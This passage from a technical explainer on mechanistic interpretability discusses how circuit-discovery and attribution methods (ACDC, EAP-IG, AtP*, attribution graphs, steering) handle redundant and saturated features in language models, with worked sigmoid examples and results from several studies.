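To build one circuit that includes all three types, Chen and colleagues combine the tests. In their version of ACDC, the algorithm deletes a connection only if its effect in the clean run plus its effect in the corrupted run is below the cutoff. For either feature in the sigmoid example, the sum is 0.878 with a constant of −2 or −6, and 0.964 with a constant of −4, so a cutoff of 0.2 keeps both features in all three cases. (With two features, half of this sum is the Shapley value.)

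### What the combined circuits gained

Chen and colleagues tested the combination on GPT-2 small with three tasks. The first was IOI. In the second, the model had to complete the second year so that it was later than the first, as in "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". In the third, it had to choose the right pronoun, as in "Many girls insulted", which should continue with "themselves".

They measured completeness by deleting the circuit and checking how badly the rest of the model did the task. If a circuit omits one input to an OR gate, that input stays in the rest of the model and the behaviour partly survives. At sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections, deleting the combined circuits hurt performance more than deleting circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The gap was widest for EAP, which misses OR gates entirely when it uses only noising.

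The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, two noising circuits from EdgePruning differed in about 90 more connections, on average, than two combined circuits did. The gap was 22 connections for ACDC and 5 for EAP. This pattern would appear if noising chose arbitrarily between interchangeable connections. For EdgePruning, though, the combined mask averages a noising mask and a denoising mask, and averaging alone tends to make results more stable.

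Faithfulness, the ability of the circuit to reproduce the model's output by itself, hardly improved except with EAP. The gate analysis predicts this, because a circuit needs only one input from each OR gate to reproduce the output. A faithfulness test therefore gives a researcher no reason to look for the other inputs. Chen and colleagues concede that without a gain in faithfulness it is hard to show that their circuits are better, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

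The connections classified in the IOI circuit fit what researchers already knew about its heads. The inputs to each OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same role, as expected if those inputs are interchangeable. AND gates usually combined inputs from heads with different roles. For example, one kind of head that helps detect the repeated name needed input both from heads that match duplicate words and from heads that look at the previous word. The three name movers were inputs to an ADDER gate at the output, so their direct contributions add up, even though other heads respond when a researcher removes them.

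### Mismatched cutoffs

The sorting rule's result depends on the cutoff the researcher sets for each test. Suppose a connection has an effect of 0.48 in both tests, and the cutoff is 0.4 for noising and 0.5 for denoising. The connection appears only in the noising circuit, so it counts as an AND connection although it is an ADDER connection.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of unequal circuit sizes by fixing an IOI noising circuit at 100 connections and varying the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. Many ADDER connections ended up in the AND group when the denoising circuit was much too small, and in the OR group when it was much too large. The errors were acceptable when the sizes were roughly equal, so they used circuits of similar size throughout.

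If two circuits contain the same number of connections and share some of them, each has the same number left over, so the AND and OR counts must be equal whatever the model computes. The circuits in the study were similar but not always equal in size, so the counts could differ. They are still poor evidence of how common each gate is.

The counts also depended on the discovery method. ACDC produced nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP and EdgePruning produced far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning also found few AND connections. ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output with every method. This result fits Mueller's expectation that shared effects will often be additive, but it doesn't establish what fraction of the model's features are redundant.

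### Injecting features without a matched prompt

Because many behaviours have no convenient corrupted prompt, Mueller recommends two more general tests, ablating a component when it is active and injecting a high activation when it is inactive. He would include the component in the causal graph if either the ablation weakens the behaviour or the injection produces it. This rule detects both OR and AND gates, but it also keeps the false positives from both tests.

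Because single ablations had rarely worked, *Many Are My Names* relies on steering, which adds a feature's direction to the residual stream. The researchers argue that redundancy can't undermine this test, because steering adds a signal instead of removing one of several sources. They steered Gemma 3 4B at every token, once towards the feature and once away from it, by twice the feature's highest recorded activation.

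Each feature was tested with 72 responses in six groups of 12, and a second language model looked for consistent changes. A feature passed if at least 10 of the 12 responses in two or more groups showed the same effect. But many random directions of similar strength passed too. Of the 50 tested at each of three layers, 36, 30 and 20 passed.

A strong injection can have an effect even if its direction is almost unrelated to the downstream feature. If the direction's dot product with that feature's encoder vector is only 0.05 and the feature needs 4 units to activate, injecting 80 units is enough. A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence about any particular feature, and researchers have to look at the kind of change. Of the 529 selected features, 15 gave the model's characters the traits of an AI assistant, but none of the 86 random directions that passed did. At the selected features'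 rates, about three or four of the random directions should have done so, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation for the difference.

The researchers also injected some of these features at lower strengths, a quarter and a half of a typical peak activation. They measured movement along a direction that separates the assistant from role-played characters. Injecting a feature can move the activations along that direction just because the two are similar, so they estimated this effect with 40 random SAE features and subtracted it. This control is stricter than using a random direction of the same length, which would not account for that similarity.

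### Natural and unnatural strength

An injected feature may have an effect that it never has at natural strength. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that distinguishes unknown names from known ones. Earlier researchers had shown that injecting it makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li repeated the injection on 400 questions about unknown names, and the share the model declined rose from 33 to 79 percent.

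They then set the feature to specific values at the last token of the name, using 400 new questions. Without an edit, its value never exceeded 31.7.

| Value of the feature | Questions the model declined |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its normal range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the level the earlier intervention reached | 49.0% |

The increase at the natural value was too small to distinguish from zero. Only the unnatural value had a clear effect. That effect was smaller than in the original intervention, probably because the original also edited the tokens after the name.

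A null result at natural strength could also mean that the test isn't sensitive enough. Che and Li checked this with another direction, linked to refusing an instruction. They set it to its average value on prompts the model was told to refuse, and refusals rose by 29 percentage points. Natural values can therefore have large effects in this model.

As with joint ablation, features set to natural values can still combine into an unnatural state. The result also depends on how a researcher writes the values into the model. Che and Li inserted the same values for a set of grammar features in two ways. The method that came closer to the requested values reproduced less of the behaviour (80 percent, against 95 percent for the other), because later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's features.

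### Adding and removing the same feature

Che and Li copy the feature's value between matched real prompts, so they don't have to choose a strength. To install the feature, they copy its value from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't, and to remove it they copy in the other direction. They divide each effect by the natural difference between the two prompts, so a feature that fully accounts for the difference scores 1 on both installation and removal.

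In the sigmoid example with a constant of −2, installing one feature gives $0.762/0.878 = 0.87$, and removing it gives $0.117/0.878 = 0.13$. With a constant of −6, the two numbers swap.

| Feature or direction | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid example, constant −2 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Sigmoid example, constant −6 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
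| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Unknown-name SAE feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 147 grammar features together, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Each known–unknown direction is the average difference between activations on known and unknown names at a single token. Llama's direction looks like one of several interchangeable causes, while Gemma's looks more like one of several necessary causes.

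Another test makes the interpretation of the Llama results less certain. Che and Li edited an earlier layer, which changed both the direction and the behaviour. Restoring the direction to its natural value then reversed only 26 percent of the effect on behaviour. If the direction were one input to a simple OR gate, restoring it should have reversed most of the effect. Copies at other tokens or responses in later layers may explain why removal had so little effect, but a simple pair of siblings doesn't fit all three results.

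Che and Li changed all 147 grammar features that Marks and colleagues had labelled. This set was nearly complete, so few redundant features remained outside it to mask the effect of removing the features or block the effect of adding them. As a control, Che and Li changed random sets with the same number of features and similar firing rates, which shifted the logit difference by 0.28 to 0.65, compared with a natural difference of 7.32. The control edits were about half as large as the grammar edits, but that difference is too small to explain why they had so little effect.

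*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) also tests both adding and removing one direction. After a series of injections produced the target behaviour, the researchers removed the direction at all 80 layers. The behaviour dropped from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing, but this is a weak control because the residual stream usually contains little of any one random direction, so removing one is a very small edit. A better control would remove a direction that accounts for about as much of the stream as the tested direction does.

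### Sufficient without contributing

Injecting a feature tests it in an altered run, so even with a natural value, a matched prompt and good controls, the result doesn't establish that the feature contributed in the original run. The backup formula from earlier, $y = q + (1-q)b$, gives a counterexample. In the original run $q$ and $b$ are both 1, and in the corrupted run both are 0. Restoring $b$ to 1 in the corrupted run raises $y$ from 0 to 1, so the backup is sufficient for the whole behaviour even though it contributed nothing in the original run. Denoising gives the same result for this backup as for a sibling in a true OR gate, so sorting connections by gate type doesn't distinguish them. Restoring the feature after an upstream edit doesn't distinguish them either, because if the edit sets both $q$ and $b$ to 0, restoring $b$ again raises $y$ to 1.

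An injected feature may also have been inactive in the original run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that steering can bypass the upstream computation that would normally create the feature. Activating a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge on a prompt about tax law shows what the model does with that feature, but not how it produced its usual answer.

Inferring a feature's contribution from the effect of adding it works for the siblings in the sigmoid example, because neither sibling's input to $B$ depends on the other. It fails for the backup, whose contribution depends on the primary component. To tell which case applies, a researcher has to measure what the feature contributes in the unedited run.

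## Measuring the input to the downstream feature directly

In the sigmoid example, the pre-activation of 6 is the sum of 4 from $a_1$, 4 from $a_2$ and a constant of −2. A researcher can calculate all three terms from the model's weights and a normal run, without intervening on any feature. The sigmoid is applied only after this sum, and its flattening reduces the ablation effect to 0.117.

This measurement also gives −3 for each inhibitor of $C$, although ablating either one changes nothing. It distinguishes siblings from a dormant backup, which contributes 0 in the normal run.

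For transcoder features, this is the contribution $z_A\,(d_A \cdot e_D)$ given earlier, which is the upstream feature's activation times the dot product of its output direction and $D$'s input direction. A feature with an activation of 5 and a dot product of 0.8 contributes 4, as does one with an activation of 2 and a dot product of 2.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues calculate these contributions for all the active features on a prompt, holding attention patterns and normalisation divisors fixed. Their replacement model uses transcoder features instead of MLPs and adds back the transcoder's errors on that prompt, so it reproduces the original model's output exactly. They point out that it may still use different mechanisms.

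In the attribution graph, the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between them. One route is the residual stream. Others go through attention heads, which apply a fixed linear transformation once their patterns are frozen.

When feature A affects feature C partly through feature B, the route through B has its own edges. Ordinary derivatives combine this indirect effect with A's direct effect on C, so separating them takes extra work. David Udell subtracted the indirect routes when he replicated the gradient method of Marks and colleagues on GPT-2 small. The top feature matched the model's next token on only two of the five prompts he examined. Most of the strongest upstream features for those two had no clear meaning, so an edge can measure a contribution correctly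 without explaining much.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They rescale the edges into each node so that the absolute values add up to 1, then score each node by its influence on the output along all paths. Two equal siblings get equal shares of $D$'s influence, however flat the curve is beyond the pre-activation. The default pruning removes about 90 percent of nodes and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour.

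Pruning can still discard diluted features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps the 7,500 most influential features, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops edges below a cutoff. A researcher who suspects dilution should add up the contributions before pruning.

### Grouping features for an intervention

In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of the features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but all three have positive edges to the same downstream features. Ameisen and colleagues treat such features as one unit, called a supernode. Intervening on only one would leave the other two active.

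They choose the groups by hand, because no automatic method they tried covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping and compares interventions on the groups with interventions on random sets that have the same number of features in each layer.

To test a supernode, Ameisen and colleagues set each of its features to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group weakened the features that promote "DA". This edit is stronger than an ablation. In the sigmoid example, reversing $a_1$ alone changes the pre-activation to $-4 + 4 - 2 = -2$, so $B$ falls to 0.119, the same value as when both features are ablated. Reversal can thus cancel the input from one redundant feature of equal strength, but it gives the reversed feature a negative activation, which it never has in a normal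 run.

They also compared the graphs with ordinary ablations. Influence scores between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the upstream feature affected the downstream one, so the graphs predict many, but not all, of the model's responses. When they made the same edit in the model and in its replacement, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and diverged further in later layers.

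### What the graphs leave out

Freezing the normalisation divisor helps reveal siblings. In the earlier example of two features that each write 4 units, holding the divisor at its original value of 8.54 gives each feature a share of $4/8.54 = 0.468$. The two shares add up to the full 0.936, whereas removing either feature and recomputing the divisor lowers the result by only 0.136.

Freezing attention has the opposite effect. If two features each add 4 to a token's attention score, they help determine how much information the head takes from that token. The graph treats the resulting weight as a constant, so it attributes none of it to the features. In the "DAG" example, "National" has little influence on the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly through attention. Their interventions can't test this because those also hold attention fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation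 Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of features and adds this information to the graphs.

The graphs include error terms as nodes, so a researcher can see how much of a pre-activation comes from an unlabelled source. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so she can't trace that part further back. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer.

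The graphs also include only active features. Since $C$ is at zero, neither $C$ nor the two contributions of −3 would appear. To find hidden inhibitors, a researcher has to choose the inactive feature herself and calculate its inputs.

### Using a feature as the target

The choice of target also determines which upstream features a search can find. When Mueller changed the target from Pythia-70M's output to its succession feature, he found the number and list features that the original circuit lacked. He also found a second chain, in which lowest-layer features for commas fed features for commas within lists of numbers, which fed features for comma-separated number lists. These inputs suggested that the target feature responds mainly to numbers, rather than to succession in general as it had seemed to. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024)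 also traces circuits to either the output or an intermediate feature.

The search also picked up features for numbers inside citations, probably because the dataset contained many citations. Mueller warns that including every local cause would make a circuit too large to understand. He recommends keeping some of them and using more varied data to filter out those that matter only for a particular kind of text.

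The original circuit could miss these features because counterfactual dependence isn't always transitive. Mueller borrows an example from Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Her ducking depends on the boulder, and her survival depends on her ducking. But her survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because she would have survived without it.

Siblings can produce the same pattern. Let $D = \text{ReLU}(4a_1 + 4a_2 - 2)$, with $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, and suppose that the output changes only if $D$ falls below 1. Removing $a_1$ lowers $D$ from 6 to 2, so $D$ depends on $a_1$. Setting $D$ to zero changes the output, so the output depends on $D$. But the output doesn't depend on $a_1$, because $D$ stays above 1 without it.

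Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee transitivity from A through B to C:

- A must be able to bring about every value that B can take.
- Every path from A to C must go through B.

The sibling example fails the first condition, because $a_1$ can't bring $D$ below 2 while $a_2$ is active. The hiker example fails the second, because the boulder also threatens her directly. Mueller expects both conditions to fail often in neural networks, where many units influence each feature and many paths bypass it. He therefore advises researchers to treat each edge as a local claim. Edges from $a_1$ to $D$ and from $D$ to the output don't establish that removing $a_1$ would change the output.

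### Gradients on the flat part of a curve

Direct contributions measure the input to $D$. To estimate a feature's effect on something beyond a nonlinear function, researchers often use gradients, multiplying the change in the feature's activation by the slope of the output at the normal run. In the sigmoid example, the slope for each feature is $4B(1-B)$, or about 0.01, which is roughly a twelfth of the 0.117 that ablation would give.

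Integrated gradients use the average slope along a path instead of the slope at its end. If the path raises both features from 0 to 1 at the same rate, each feature gets

$$\int_0^1 4\,\sigma'(8t-2)\,dt = \frac{\sigma(6)-\sigma(-2)}{2} = 0.439$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\sigma'$ its slope. More generally, if a downstream activation depends only on a pre-activation with contributions $c_i$, this method gives each feature the fraction $c_i / \sum_j c_j$ of the total change. For two equal features, the result is the same as the Shapley value.

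The table shows each feature's effect by each measure, with a negative number for an inhibitor.

| Measure | Sigmoid, constant −2 | Sigmoid, constant −6 | Hidden inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to the pre-activation | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| Single ablation | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.010 | 0.420 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.439 | 0.439 | −0.5 |

Integrated gradients recover the effects of both siblings and both hidden inhibitors. But they give the same value in the first two columns, so they don't show whether either feature alone is enough or both are necessary.

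The path also has to start with both features off. If it starts with $a_2$ already active, integrated gradients attribute only 0.117 to $a_1$, the same as ablating $a_1$ alone.

### Testing integrated gradients on circuits

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied integrated gradients to edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient method that missed both heads of the OR gate in Chen and colleagues' noising experiment. EAP scores all 32,491 edges between GPT-2 small's components with two forward runs and one backward run. The new method, EAP-IG, blends the corrupted and clean prompts' embeddings in five different proportions and averages the gradients. In the sigmoid example, using five evenly spaced points that end at the normal run would give each feature 0.389 instead of the exact 0.439. In a real model, the two features may rise at different rates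 as the embeddings change, so the shares could differ.

"Have Faith in Faithfulness" compares circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. It corrupts all the edges outside each circuit and measures how much of the original performance remains. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because the method missed an essential connection from the embeddings to the first MLP. On IOI, though, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the original performance when scored by logit difference, while those from patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

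*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) also uses EAP-IG because a fully active neuron can have a gradient near zero. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't establish completeness, so their results don't show how often EAP-IG finds both siblings.

### Better estimates of single ablations

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind developed AtP*, which has the narrower aim of estimating the effect of patching each component alone. It uses estimates because patching every neuron at every token individually can take billions of runs. The simpler version, attribution patching, fails in two ways.

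The first is saturated attention. When one query or key changes, AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the later steps. If two features each add 4 to an attention score in the sigmoid example, recalculating with one feature removed gives an effect of 0.117, while the gradient estimate is 0.01. Removing both features has an effect of 0.878, which separate recalculations don't measure because the other feature stays active in each one.

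The second is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −5 instead of −4, the estimated total is 0. AtP* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the cancellation, the estimate is 5, the direct effect.

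Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their prompts included an IOI sentence, random text, and one that names a city and asks for its country. They counted how many runs it took to find the components with the largest single effects. Attribution patching beat the other approximations, and AtP* improved on it. In the 12-billion-parameter model on the city prompt, most of the gain for attention components came from recalculating attention.

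They also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large any missed effect could be. The estimate for each component is unbiased if effects are additive, but the effects of siblings aren't. The method also defines a missed effect as the effect of patching one component, so even a perfect result wouldn't rule out two components that mask each other.

### Estimating joint effects

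Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, try to estimate the joint effect instead. They describe a problem that occurs when an attention head gathers the same information from several tokens. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing the first token's score shifts its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only when both scores are removed.

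The gradient disappears too. If $s_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $g_j$ is the output's sensitivity to that weight, the gradient for token $j$'s score is

$$s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

The first two tokens have equal sensitivities, so their difference is zero, and the third token has no weight.

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) evens out the attention weights when calculating gradients. Weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, for example, become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The third token then contributes more to the gradient, and its difference from the other two keeps the gradient from vanishing. GIM also freezes the normalisation divisors. It halves gradients where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because ordinary gradients count that input twice.

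Edin and colleagues found this masking in every input across seven language models. In the cases they selected, removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the summed effects of removing each one separately. Their modified gradients approximated the joint effect more closely than ordinary gradients did.

They also tested GIM on a circuit benchmark with four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. GIM averaged 2.13 on a measure of how well the circuits perform at different sizes, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. GIM and EAP-IG scored similarly on a second measure, which tests how closely the circuits match the full model. Like the tests of EAP-IG, this benchmark doesn't check whether a circuit contains all the siblings.

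It is also unclear how much the attention correction contributes. In a separate test on the importance of input tokens, leaving it out usually did less harm than leaving out either of the other two changes, and sometimes improved the result. Edin and colleagues concede that the correction assumes all interacting attention scores change together, which may be false for a particular edit.

### When redundant components have large gradients

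Gradients don't always underestimate redundant components. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists than those in training. He ranked each model's 16 attention heads and four MLPs twice, once by gradient size and once by the accuracy lost when he ablated each one. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting.

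In the sorting models, some early components had large gradients but seemed unimportant when ablated alone. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing the group lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict. But 14 is the ratio of the joint loss to the average single loss, not to the sum of the single losses. For a group of four, the joint loss would be about 3.5 times that sum. The results also varied widely. In one model, the average single loss was 9 points and the joint loss was 14, so if that group had two or more members, it showed no masking.

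These large gradients don't contradict the sigmoid example, because Ye measured a different gradient, that of the loss with respect to each component's weights. He also chose lists that the models often got wrong, where the loss is less likely to be flat. Early layers had larger gradients overall, so a component's position may explain part of its rank. The study is evidence that gradient size can be a poor guide to importance, but Ye didn't test the activation-based estimates that AtP* and EAP-IG use.

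### A contribution the outcome may not need

A direct contribution shows that a signal reached the downstream feature, but not that the outcome depended on it. In the sigmoid example, each of the two features contributes 4 whatever the constant is, but with a constant of −20, $B$ stays near zero with or without them. A researcher still has to intervene to learn whether the outcome depends on the contribution.

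Ameisen and colleagues argue that a mechanism can matter even if it isn't strictly necessary for the output, because several mechanisms often work in parallel. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, one path calculates the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the features for a final 6 in the first number changed the answer from 95 to 98, leaving the tens digit the same. These paths contribute to the same answer, but they aren't siblings because they supply different information.

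Weights alone aren't enough to identify siblings either, because two features may both match $D$'s input direction but never be active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights into or out of a feature connect it to apparently unrelated concepts. Weighting the connections by how often the features are active together made them easier to interpret, but some connections with extremely small weights then ranked highly.

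The contributions also depend on which features the transcoder has learned. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path containing only Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The merged version is easier to read, but it hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other across layers. If the model uses that loop, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

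A transcoder can also become less accurate when the model changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a fact in a model but kept the original transcoder. The replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but barely changed on prompts about neighbouring facts. Training the transcoder further on general text didn't restore the score.

Using the model's own neurons avoids the need for a transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject–verb agreement benchmark. But the neurons' contributions are still only inputs, and scoring their effect on the output with gradients has the same saturation problem.
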